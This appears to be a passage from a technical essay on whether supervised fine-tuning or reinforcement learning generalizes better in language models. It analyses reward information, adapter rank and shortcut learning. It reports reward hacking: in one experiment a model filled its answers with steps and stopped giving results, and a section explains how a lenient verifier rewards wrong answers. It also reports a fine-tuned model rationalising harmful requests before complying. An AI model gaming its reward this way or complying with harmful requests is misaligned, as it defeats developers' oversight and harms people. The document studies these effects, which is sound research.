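The scores fell sharply, then recovered and ended above where they started. In the main run, LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and GPQA-Diamond from 44.1% to 63.3%, though the paper's appendix gives the starting GPQA score as 41.8%. Models from other families also improved late in training, but the dip was not always as clear.

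Answer length helps explain the dip. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers that kept pursuing approaches that didn't work. At step 40, for example, it spent a whole geometry answer on an equation it couldn't solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. By step 640, it made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, but found it by solving the problem another way and corrected it. The model seems to have learned the form of long reasoning before it learned to use it to solve problems.

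With batch size fixed and 640 updates in each run, repeating examples helped more than using a wider variety. Eight passes through about 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass through all 20,000 gave 46.8%. If SFT only memorized its examples, one would expect the repeated training to transfer worse. Broad overfitting appeared only when the researchers doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 epochs.

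These results seem to conflict with the card game results, where longer SFT made the model worse under new rules. The training data probably explains much of the difference. A pattern as simple as a fixed card value seems unlikely to reproduce thousands of long solutions to varied mathematics problems.

### Which examples transfer

The same study changed the examples while keeping the training schedule fixed. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter model.

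| SFT examples | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long, checked solutions | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Short solutions from NuminaMath | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long solutions to the Countdown game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

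The solutions in NuminaMath were written by people, and some skip steps. Training on them lowered all four scores, including the one for mathematics, even though the problems were the same as in the other mathematics sets. Earlier studies of SFT often used NuminaMath, so the problems they attributed to SFT may have come from poor examples. Quality may not be the whole explanation, because the other solutions came from a model in the same family as the student, and their style was probably closer to the student's own.

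Countdown is a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on Countdown solutions improved the model's performance in programming and science, although the solutions contain neither. The solutions include many failed attempts, checks and fresh starts, which suggests that the model learned a way of working that it could use elsewhere. The improvement depended on the starting model. InternLM2.5-20B, which was weaker at mathematics, rose only from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH500 after the same training.

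Small models sometimes copied a surface trait of their examples, the length of the solutions, without the benefits. After eight epochs on the long mathematics solutions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 9.1% to 7.0% on LiveCodeBench and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond. It improved on some other tests, such as MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, where it rose from 22.0% to 33.7%. Its answers on AIME 2024 averaged about 30,000 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated that it should check them until it ran out of space.

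Training on long solutions also made the 14-billion-parameter model less safe. The share of 300 harmful requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from 20.0% to 53.7%, but only to 23.3% when the examples left out the long reasoning. The model trained on long solutions often began with a warning, argued that the request could have an educational purpose, and then complied. The study didn't report the same safety test for RL, so this doesn't show that imitation is more dangerous. Jin and colleagues saw a large drop on a safety benchmark after RL alone.

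### SFT and RL on the same problems

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* compares SFT with two RL runs using GRPO, which differed in how they rewarded the format of the answer. All three used the same starting model, problems, batch size, limit on answer length and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, scoring 55.1% on LiveCodeBench against 44.0% for the better RL run, and 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond against 51.2%. On instruction following, SFT scored 68.9%, between the RL runs' 65.9% and 69.7%.

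This is weak evidence that SFT is better, because the RL runs seem to have gone badly. The better run reached only 19.7% on AIME 2024, while Huan and colleagues' RL model reached 55.7% from the same starting model. The comparison also didn't equalize compute.

A rough alternative is to compare the well-trained SFT model with Huan and colleagues' RL model. SFT gained 17.6 points on LiveCodeBench, 19.2 on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7 on IFEval, while RL gained 10.9, 15.1 and 0.8. The studies used different training problems and got different scores for the starting model, so these figures can't show which method transfers better. However, they remove the main reason for thinking that RL on mathematics transfers better to other tasks.

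Unlike RL, SFT had the advantage of a stronger model to imitate. The results were similar when the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a model known for learning to reason through RL, so good imitation may pass on some of what a teacher model learned from reward. This matters when choosing a training method because a developer at the frontier may have no stronger model to imitate.

### Leaving out the hardest examples

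*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* attributes part of RL's advantage to the questions it learns from. GRPO gets no signal from questions that the model always or never answers correctly, so it concentrates on those the model sometimes gets right, while SFT learns from every question.

To test this, the researchers had a model that reads images answer each training question eight times. They called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equal numbers of questions from each group. One task was to name the object in a photograph, and the OOD tests included ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in paintings, drawings and other art.

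Training the 7-billion-parameter model on hard or medium examples raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs by about the same amount, from 78.3% to just over 85%. But on ImageNet-R, hard examples lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 43.3%, while medium examples raised it slightly to 58.7%. Hard examples also produced larger gradients, so they had more influence on the weights. Making hard examples just 5% of the training set lowered ImageNet-R accuracy by 3.7 points compared with leaving them all out.

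The main comparison averaged four OOD tests, two on naming objects and two on finding a described object in an image.

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on all examples | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| GRPO on all examples | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4% | 61.1% |

The paper reports the last figure as 62.1%, but its four test scores average 61.1%. With this correction, filtered SFT still scored higher than GRPO on average. It was also three to five times as fast, including the time needed to sort the examples.

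Most of the lead comes from ImageNet-R, and GRPO did best at both model sizes on one of the two object-finding tests. These experiments also trained only a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all the weights of the smaller model, GRPO scored 50.6% on ImageNet-R, compared with 45.0% for SFT on medium examples and 35.0% for ordinary SFT. Filtering therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between ordinary SFT and GRPO.

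Another experiment, on school science and mathematics questions with images, helps separate the effect of the training method from that of the teacher. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.9% after SFT on a stronger model's solutions, 53.2% after SFT on its own correct answers, and 53.1% after GRPO. The best result, 55.3%, came from SFT on the stronger model's solutions to medium-difficulty questions only. In this experiment, the choice and source of examples mattered more than whether training used imitation or reward.

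This study bears more directly on shortcuts than the work on mathematics does. ImageNet-R changes the texture and style of the objects, so the drop after training on hard examples could mean the model had learned to rely on details specific to photographs. The researchers didn't check which features it used, and other kinds of overfitting could cause the same drop.

### What changes inside the models

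Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, examined models' internal activity to find out why RL transfers better. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the 47,000 mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues collected. RL again transferred better. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, the smaller model's score rose from 78.5% to 89.5% with RL and fell to 51.8% with SFT.

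To compare the models, they used a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activity of several models with one shared list of features. For each feature k, the crosscoder has a set of output weights W for each model, and larger weights mean that the feature accounts for more of that model's activity. The share that belongs to the fine-tuned model is

share = ‖W(tuned, k)‖ / (‖W(start, k)‖ + ‖W(tuned, k)‖).

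A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally. A share near 1 means the feature is new in the fine-tuned model, and a share near 0 means training has removed it.

Most features were near 0.5 after either method. SFT produced many more features near 1 and more near 0 than RL did, so it added and removed more features. SFT's most distinctive features appeared early and changed little afterward, while RL's kept changing until near the end of training. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in a Llama model. RL had no KL penalty in these experiments, so a penalty can't explain why RL changed the features less.

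They then searched for features responsible for the better transfer. They took test questions that the starting model got wrong and the RL model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the RL model on all five test sets. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Switching them off made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of these questions. Turning them up in the starting models corrected 12.5% to 56%, with similar effects on two test sets not used in the search.

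The features clearly affect the answers, but it is less clear that they carry a general ability to reason. The researchers tested them only on questions that RL had changed from wrong to right. On those questions, disrupting the RL model can only lower its score, and changing the starting model can only raise that model's score. The paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect comes from disruption alone.

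Some of the features may just help the model answer multiple-choice questions. The larger starting model scored 77.6% on CommonsenseQA, while the smaller one scored 20.1%, about what guessing among five options would give. That score probably understates the smaller model's knowledge. If RL mainly taught it to pick one of the options, the same features would help on every multiple-choice test.

The SFT models had also trained for only one epoch, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that transfer was still poor at that point. A model trained for eight epochs might have different features.

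The number of new features doesn't show whether a model relies on a shortcut, because both new and old features could represent either useful methods or misleading cues. Shi and colleagues conclude that RL mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has. That could preserve useful knowledge, but it is also how one would expect a model to come to rely on a shortcut.

### What each comparison held equal

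| Study | Held equal | Not held equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Starting model and mathematics problems | Only SFT had a teacher's solutions | RL transferred better, especially to programming and following instructions |
| Poyarkov and colleagues, repeating Liu and colleagues | Starting model and robot task | Amount of training; demonstrations for SFT, practice for RL | OOD success of 0.77 for RL and 0.62 for SFT |
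| Fu and Liu | Starting models and datasets | RL had an SFT warm-up first | RL ahead by 0.3 to 6.6 points with a right-or-wrong reward |
| *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* | Starting model, problems, batch size and number of updates | Computation; only SFT had a teacher's solutions | SFT ahead on all five reasoning benchmarks, against weak RL runs |
| *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* | Starting model and number of updates | Only SFT had its hard examples removed | OOD average of 61.1% for filtered SFT and 59.5% for RL (7-billion-parameter model) |
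| Shi and colleagues | Starting models, problems and one epoch of training | Learning rate; only SFT had a teacher's solutions | RL transferred better and changed fewer internal features |

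## How much information does one episode of reward carry?

A pass-or-fail reward gives the model at most one bit of information per episode, however long the answer is. In imitation, an example answer of 1,000 tokens carries roughly 1,000 bits, though many of them concern wording that doesn't affect success. This gap helps explain why RL can work by changing very little in a model, and why it needs so much computation. The one-bit limit restricts how much a model can learn from reward but doesn't determine which features it learns to use, so it doesn't show that RL makes models rely more on shortcuts.

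### The one-bit limit

In information theory, an outcome with probability q carries −log₂ q bits, so a rare outcome carries more than an expected one. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p. A pass then carries −log₂ p bits and a failure −log₂(1−p) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average, called the entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

The entropy of a pass/fail reward peaks at 1 bit, when the probability of a pass, p, is 0.5. At p = 0.1 it is 0.47 bits, because a pass carries 3.3 bits but happens only one time in ten, and a failure carries 0.15 bits. At p = 0.01 it is 0.08 bits.

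An RL update can change billions of weights, and the answer behind it can run to thousands of tokens, so one might expect the update to contain more than this. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from September 2025, proves that it can't. The update from one answer is a product, G = S × A, where S is the gradient of the answer's log-probability and A is the advantage. S depends only on the model and the answer it wrote, so it would be the same under any grading rule. Only A depends on the rule, and multiplying it by S adds no information. Therefore

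I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A),

where R is the unknown grading rule, "history" is everything that happened earlier in training, and I is the number of bits that the update reveals about R.

A finer grading scale raises the limit slowly. A reward with 32 levels carries at most 5 bits. The proof covers only policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO and PPO. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that a model could learn much more from the same episode if RL also trained it to predict its environment.

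### What a demonstration contains

By the same measure, each token of an imitation example carries −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and the total grows with the length of the example. Thinking Machines Lab put the usual figure at about 1 bit per token. Summing the loss over a first pass through the data gives an upper limit on the bits a model would need to memorize the whole dataset.

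The model doesn't need to memorize a solution to learn the task. If the writer of a solution picks at random among eight equally good opening phrases, memorizing the opening takes 3 bits, none of which help with the next problem. Tokens that the model can already predict, such as the second half of a routine calculation, carry almost no information. So an unknown and possibly small number of the 1,000 bits in a 1,000-token solution concern how to solve problems of that kind.

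### Storing the reward in a small adapter

If RL supplies so few bits, a small change to the model should be enough to hold them. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, U and V, alongside it:

W′ = W + (α/r)UV.

The rank r is the number of columns in U and rows in V, and α is a fixed constant. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers.

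Thinking Machines Lab trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the whole run could supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters. Earlier work suggests that a network can store around 2 bits per parameter, which would give the adapter nearly 20 times the capacity it needs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through RL without SFT first. At one bit per episode, its 5.3 million episodes supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte.

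Even these limits are too high, because verdicts on different attempts at the same problem give overlapping information. If the correct answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, identifying it takes about 10 bits, so 32 verdicts can't reveal 32 bits about how the verifier will grade answers to that problem.

The experiment went as predicted. With RL, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning when each used its own best learning rate, which was about ten times higher for LoRA. A larger run on harder problems with Qwen3-8B gave nearly identical learning curves at every rank. With SFT, low-rank adapters kept pace at first but fell behind on large datasets, at a point that depended on their rank.

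Success at rank 1 is weak evidence for the bit count, since it may occur with dense feedback too. In a Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with one verdict per answer, one score per reasoning step, or one grade per token. If the number of bits determined the necessary rank, the denser rewards should have needed larger adapters. In 54 runs, rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning with all three types of reward. However, the test had only 100 questions. The runs were also short, with just 1,600 answers of at most 1,536 tokens each, so even a grade for every token may not have used up a rank-1 adapter's capacity.

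Other experiments suggest that ease of training matters at least as much as capacity. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 40.5% on mathematics tests after training at rank 1, the same as before training. It reached 42.5% at rank 32 and 44.9% with full fine-tuning. They tried no learning rate above 0.00001 for LoRA, so the rank-1 adapter may have learned too slowly rather than lacked capacity. In Kazakov and Javat's *Structure Over Scale* (2026), Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 77.3% at rank 32 but fell to 4.7% at rank 128, which a shortage of capacity can't explain. In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), which combined a reward for the whole answer with a teacher's grades, changing the rank from 8 to 128 made almost no difference.

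A sharper test uses adapters far smaller than rank 1. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fixed the directions in which the weights could change and trained only a few numbers that set how far to move along them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Trained parameters | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
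| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each hold 208 bits. The RL run had about 90,000 episodes, so the limit of one bit per episode allowed it to learn hundreds of times more than the adapter could store. Most of the improvement evidently didn't need that much information. SFT had to update at least a million parameters to work well.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems, and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. The untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K under a different setup in the same paper, so a good part of the rise from 76% may come from the format of the answers. On a harder benchmark, MATH500, training 13 parameters still raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%. The effect was weaker in Llama models, which barely improved with fewer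 than five parameters.

### The cost of each bit

RL may need few bits, but it uses a lot of computation to get each one. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares how much information RL and pretraining provide per token of computation. He estimates that pretraining gives about 3 bits per token for most of its length. A reasoning model that writes more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a reward gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent that works through a million tokens on a long programming task gets less than a millionth of a bit per token.

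These are limits on what the model could learn, which Ord distinguishes from what it does learn. He checks the pretraining figure by multiplying GPT-4's roughly 10¹² parameters by about 30 bits each and dividing by 10¹³ training tokens, which again gives 3 bits per token. But this counts the storage the weights occupy. At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, the figure Thinking Machines Lab cites, the model would have kept only about 0.2 bits per token. The gap between the methods would then be smaller, though still very large for long tasks.

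The amount of information also depends on the success rate. The table shows the most information one verdict can carry, the surprise of seeing the right answer when only one answer is right, and the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both a pass and a failure, which GRPO requires.

| Success rate | Bits per verdict, at most | Bits from seeing the right answer | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
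|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 57% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 | 57% |

When a model rarely succeeds, being told the answer is far more informative than learning that a guess was wrong. In his version of the efficiency argument, Dwarkesh Patel adds that a model spends most of its training at these low success rates. If each tenfold rise in the success rate requires about the same computation, going from one in 100,000 to one in ten takes four equal stages, and rewards carry little information until the last stage. This is a reason to begin with pretraining and demonstrations and to use RL once the model sometimes succeeds.

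When a question has only one right answer, knowing it is at least as informative as a verdict on a guess, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict. The bottom row seems to show the opposite when the model is usually right, but the two columns measure different things. The verdict column averages over passes and failures, while the answer column gives the surprise of one particular answer. This mismatch produces the apparent reversal above 50%, though demonstrations do have an advantage at low success rates.

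Keeping the success rate near 50% speeds up RL. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, trained models to fix software with eight attempts per task. When only one or two attempts succeeded, they restarted the model partway through a successful one, and when six or seven succeeded, partway through a failed one. The model trained only on what it wrote after the restart. This method matched the ordinary method's best score 2.01 times as fast with a 14-billion-parameter model and 1.55 times as fast with a 32-billion-parameter model. Some of the speedup came from not writing the reused part again. The balance of passes and failures also affects the size of the updates, so it's unclear how much of the speedup came from entropy.

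Ord suspects that because RL provides so little information, it will make models very skilled in the areas it trains and improve them less elsewhere. Huan and colleagues found that gains from RL on mathematics transferred to programming, which is some evidence against a simple version of this hypothesis.

### Few bits, but about success

RL often improves a model within tens or hundreds of steps, which is surprising given how few bits of information reward supplies. A July 2026 essay by Beren Millidge explains this as a difference between signal and noise. The bits from reward concern whether the model succeeded, while imitation supplies many more bits, most of which concern tokens that have little effect on the result. Morris and colleagues make much the same argument. Features that help the model succeed correlate with reward, while irrelevant features vary between attempts and cancel out.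 The model can't distinguish the two kinds of features from a single demonstration.

The comparison at 13 parameters fits this account, since such a tiny adapter is too small to store incidental wording. But SFT trained on the dataset's written solutions and RL on the model's own answers, so the source of the text could explain part of the difference.

Millidge's essay also relies on the fact that training a model to imitate its own successful answers usually works less well than RL. Both use the same text, and imitation has a target for every token, so a simple count of targets would favour imitation. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The model's successful answers differ from its ordinary answers only because a verifier selected them. The KL divergence between the two distributions is

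KL(π(y | pass)‖π(y)) = −log₂ p,

which is 1 bit at a success rate of 50% and 3.3 bits at 10%, whatever the length of the answers. The thousands of token targets contain almost no new information, because the model produced them itself. Only someone else's demonstrations can bring in thousands of bits that the model lacks, so this comparison doesn't show that such bits are mostly noise.

The RL update is also noisy, because every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If a correct solution contains an unnecessary step, the update makes that step more likely too. Over many attempts this effect should cancel out, as long as unnecessary steps are no more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

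A shortcut feature correlates with reward by definition, so resampling strengthens it along with the features that the task requires. Shortcuts therefore count as signal, and the argument about signal and noise explains only how RL can discard features that are unrelated to reward.

The argument also assumes that the reward measures what the developer wants, as Millidge notes. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts all of those plus a fifth of the wrong ones. The pass rate is 60%, so each verdict carries 0.97 bits. Only 0.61 bits are about whether the answer is right. The other 0.36 are about which wrong answers the verifier accepts, and RL trains the model on these as readily as on the rest.

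### Adding more feedback

The simplest way to add information is to score each step of a solution. A long answer then yields many scores, and the model can learn where it went wrong. However, more scores can also mean more ways to earn reward without solving the problem. In Gernitis's experiment, a separate model scored how plausible each step looked, without access to the correct answer. Training added up the scores of the remaining steps, so the model could earn more reward by writing more steps. Accuracy rose from about 38% to about 48%, then fell to zero as the model filled its answers with steps and stopped giving a final result. Checking only the final answer gave a sparser reward, but it raised accuracy to about 52% and kept it there because it was harder to game.

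On-policy distillation gets its extra information from the teacher's grade for each token. The grade, which serves as the token's advantage, compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

log π(teacher) − log π(student),

which is negative when the student found the token more likely than the teacher did. Thinking Machines give an example in which the student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The largest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the mistaken line of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost none, because it follows predictably from what came before.

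To measure the benefit, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL, and used an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. In another run, the student trained on 5,120 graded answers to a single problem and nearly matched its teacher on competition mathematics. Verdicts alone could hardly have taught it that much, since they show only which answers to that problem are correct.

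The comparison leaves out the training needed to produce the teacher. RL had to find a good strategy by trial and error, while distillation only had to copy it. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly assigns sparse reward to models able to discover better behavior, and dense grades to transferring that behavior to a smaller model. But the extra bits in dense grades describe the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, its grades train the student to do the same, token by token.

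### Amount and direction

A small amount of information can even be an advantage. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of tiny adapter as Morris and colleagues to obtain mathematical guarantees about performance on new problems. This works because an update with a very short description can't have memorized many training examples. Such guarantees normally assume that the new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems, so they don't rule out a shortcut that works throughout that distribution.

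Choosing between a shortcut and the intended skill may take only one bit of information, but training has to supply that particular bit. If both strategies pass every training problem, 5.3 million verdicts carry no information about which one the developer wants. If the shortcut fails on 1% of 10,000 problems, reward can count against it on 100 of them. The same holds for imitation, as the card game with a single training rule showed. The claim that sparse reward favours shortcut features therefore needs a further premise about which of the rewarded features the model strengthens first.

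## Why might sparse reward favour cheap features?

The argument that sparse reward leads to shortcuts has four premises about policies. A policy is the rule a model uses to choose its answers.

1. Many different policies earn the same reward in training.
2. The reward carries little information about which of them the developer wants.
3. The model's existing tendencies therefore decide which policy it ends up with.
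4. Those tendencies often favour a cheap feature, one that the model can come to rely on with little further training.

The argument that sparse reward favours shortcuts is convincing when a shortcut succeeds nearly as often as the intended method and the model already uses the shortcut far more. It is weaker as a reason to choose imitation, because example answers also fail to distinguish the shortcut from the intended method when both produce the same text. Imitation has a clear advantage only when the two give different answers, the examples are correct, and the model rarely finds the correct answer by itself.

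### Many policies earn the same reward

Porby, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, compares two ways of training a two-legged robot. In one, the robot gets no reward until it has climbed a mountain 15 kilometres away. In the other, it gets a reward at every step, and even a misplaced toe counts against it. With the detailed reward, the robot can learn little besides good walking. If training with the distant reward somehow worked, the robot might learn almost any way of getting up the mountain, such as exploiting the physics simulation to launch itself across the world.

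The same contributor cautions that sparse reward trains a model only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so a robot that flails at random will never reach the mountain. In practice, RL works when something else guides the search, such as a detailed reward or knowledge from pretraining, and that guidance also rules out most of the strange solutions. On this view, whether the training is called RL matters less than how much room it leaves for such solutions.

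In the discussion that followed, another contributor objected that a system can have enough guidance to learn and still surprise its designers, citing MuZero, a game-playing program whose chess strategies nobody could predict from its source code. Porby accepted that such systems exist, so the two didn't really disagree. But the exchange narrows the premise to the policies the model already tries now and then, and there may be only a few of them.

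Exact ties in reward between a shortcut and the intended skill may also be rare. A shortcut that works on every one of thousands of varied problems might be as hard to learn as the skill itself. The card game with a fixed value for each king produced a tie because every training prompt stated the same rule. With more varied training, the shortcut would probably fail sometimes, and the question is then how quickly training would weaken a shortcut that nearly always works.

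### The reward carries little information about which to keep

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, but the number of verdicts that can distinguish following a shortcut from doing the task matters more here. Suppose a misleading cue points to the right answer on 95% of 10,000 training prompts. Following the cue and doing the task give the same answer on 9,500 prompts, so only the other 500 can separate them, whether the developer uses reward or imitation.

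On those 500 prompts, a demonstration shows the model the right answer, while a reward only scores the model's own attempts. If the model does the task properly in 2% of its attempts and fails in the rest, a group of eight attempts includes a success about 15% of the time. In one pass, GRPO would then get a usable signal from about 75 of the 500 prompts, while imitation can use all of them.

This advantage shrinks as the model gets better at the task. If the model does the task properly in 30% of its attempts, 94% of the groups include at least one success. The advantage also shrinks when there are few possible answers, because rejecting one of two answers shows that the other is correct.

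The demonstrations also have to be correct. If the people who wrote them followed the cue too, the demonstrations for all 500 informative prompts train the model to use the shortcut, and further imitation won't correct it. A verifier that checks the true answer would reject those answers. A verdict can therefore be more reliable than a demonstration, even though it carries less information.

### The model's existing tendencies decide

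In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models whose tendencies they knew in advance. They used SFT to teach the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to act as two characters when given multiple-choice science questions labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. After SFT, the model acted as each character about half the time.

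They then ran RL using only questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions were the same apart from the label. A model that answered everything would have earned just as much reward, but SFT had not produced a policy like that for RL to select. A 27-billion-parameter version behaved the same way.

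In another version, one character reasoned in English and answered questions labelled A, while the other reasoned in Chinese and answered questions labelled B. RL on questions labelled B rewarded only the final answer, but it also reinforced Chinese reasoning because the policy that earned the reward used it. On questions labelled A, the share of Chinese reasoning rose from 40% to 95%, and accuracy fell from 55% to 11%.

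These results show that existing tendencies can decide the outcome, but they don't show that this usually happens. Barzdukas and colleagues added the odd policies themselves, and an ordinary model may well have the habit of answering every question.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) ran a test with unmodified models in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded several models for producing one particular film quote and gave no credit for coming close.

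| Model | Produces the quote before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

After SFT had raised Qwen3-8B's rate from zero to 42.8%, the same RL took it to 100%, so ability alone doesn't explain the differences. This supports porby's qualification, since sparse reward worked only where success was already within reach. A shortcut that a model uses in 20% of its attempts will be reinforced from the start, while an intended method that it uses in 0.3% may hardly be reinforced at all.

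The main objection is that a better reward can overcome a poor start. Clay and colleagues tested this on one competition mathematics problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.9% of the time. RL that rewarded only the final answer raised this to 10.2%. They then had another language model give partial credit for five key steps of the solution, and the rate rose to 92.2%. Some of the successful solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution.

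This is good evidence that RL can do more than select among common habits, but it doesn't show that sparse reward can. The partial credit required knowing the solution in advance, which makes it much like demonstrating the solution in pieces. When SFT had first reduced the model's success rate to zero, partial credit taught it some of the steps but never the final answer.

As an extreme case, Clay and colleagues also tried a random reward, which carries no information. Other researchers had found that this could improve Qwen models at mathematics, and Clay and colleagues reproduced the effect when they trained on a narrow set of mathematics prompts. They attribute it to random reward strengthening whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen is often correct. But the same training cut the score of another model, OLMo 3, from 86% to about 32% on school-level problems. The explanation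 fits OLMo less well than Qwen, because a model that starts at 86% should mostly have its correct habits strengthened.

Another objection is that RL favours likely policies only at first. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes RL in two stages. In the early stage, tokens that are both likely and rewarded gain probability. Later, once their probabilities have settled, the model occasionally samples a rarer token that earns more reward, and probability shifts towards it. If so, sparse reward would favour shortcuts only temporarily. One can calculate how long this would last in a simple case.

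### A race between three strategies

Suppose that a model picks one of several strategies for each problem. Strategy i has probability p_i and average reward r_i, and r̄ is the average reward over all strategies. In an idealized form of RL, the probabilities change according to

dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i − r̄).

A strategy's share p_i grows when its reward r_i is above average and shrinks when it is below. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types of animal spread in a population. In its solution, each p_i is proportional to its starting value times e^(r_i t).

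Suppose a model starts with a 0.20 probability of using a shortcut that succeeds 90% of the time, and a 0.02 probability of using the intended method, which always succeeds. The remaining 0.78 is spread over strategies that always fail.

| Time t | Shortcut | Intended method | Failing strategies | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 47% | 5% | 48% | 0.48 |
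| 5.9 | 83% | 15% | 2% | 0.90 |
| 23 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 6% | 94% | 0% | 0.99 |

The shortcut becomes more common than failure at t ≈ 1.5, but the intended method becomes more common than the shortcut only at t ≈ 23. Between those times, reward is a poor guide to which method the model uses. It rises from 0.20 to 0.90 by t = 5.9, then takes another 17 units of time to rise by 0.05. A developer who stops training when the reward curve flattens gets a model that uses the shortcut 83% of the time.

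The intended method catches up at

t = ln(p_shortcut/p_intended)/(r_intended − r_shortcut),

with the probabilities taken at the start. Here that is ln(10)/0.1. The head start enters only through its logarithm, so making it ten times larger just doubles the wait. The gap in success rates matters much more. If the shortcut worked half the time, the intended method would catch up at t ≈ 4.6. If it worked 99% of the time, catching up would take until t ≈ 230. And if both always succeeded, their ratio would never change. The failing strategies would die out, leaving the shortcut at 91% and the intended method at 9%.

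One of the experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues happens to test such a tie. They labelled questions with years and trained a model by SFT on a mixture of three policies. Of the examples, 80% came from a policy that answered only questions labelled 2024, 15% from one that answered up to 2025, and 5% from one that answered up to 2026. Then they ran RL on questions labelled 2025, where the last two policies earn the same reward. If the 15-to-5 ratio held, the policy that stops at 2025 would end up at 75%, but it ended up at 81%. They counted only the model's most likely answer to each question, which exaggerates small leads, so 81% is about what the equation predicts. Further RL on questions labelled 2026 moved the model to the policy that answers those, but the model still refused every question labelled 2027.

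### The same race under imitation

For imitation, the corresponding equation is dp_i/dt = q_i − p_i, where q_i is how often the demonstrators use strategy i. The model moves straight towards the demonstrators' mix of strategies, regardless of reward. If they all use the intended method, its probability overtakes the shortcut's at t ≈ 0.17 and passes 99% by t = 5. Its low starting probability hardly matters, because the model learns the method from examples and doesn't have to find it.

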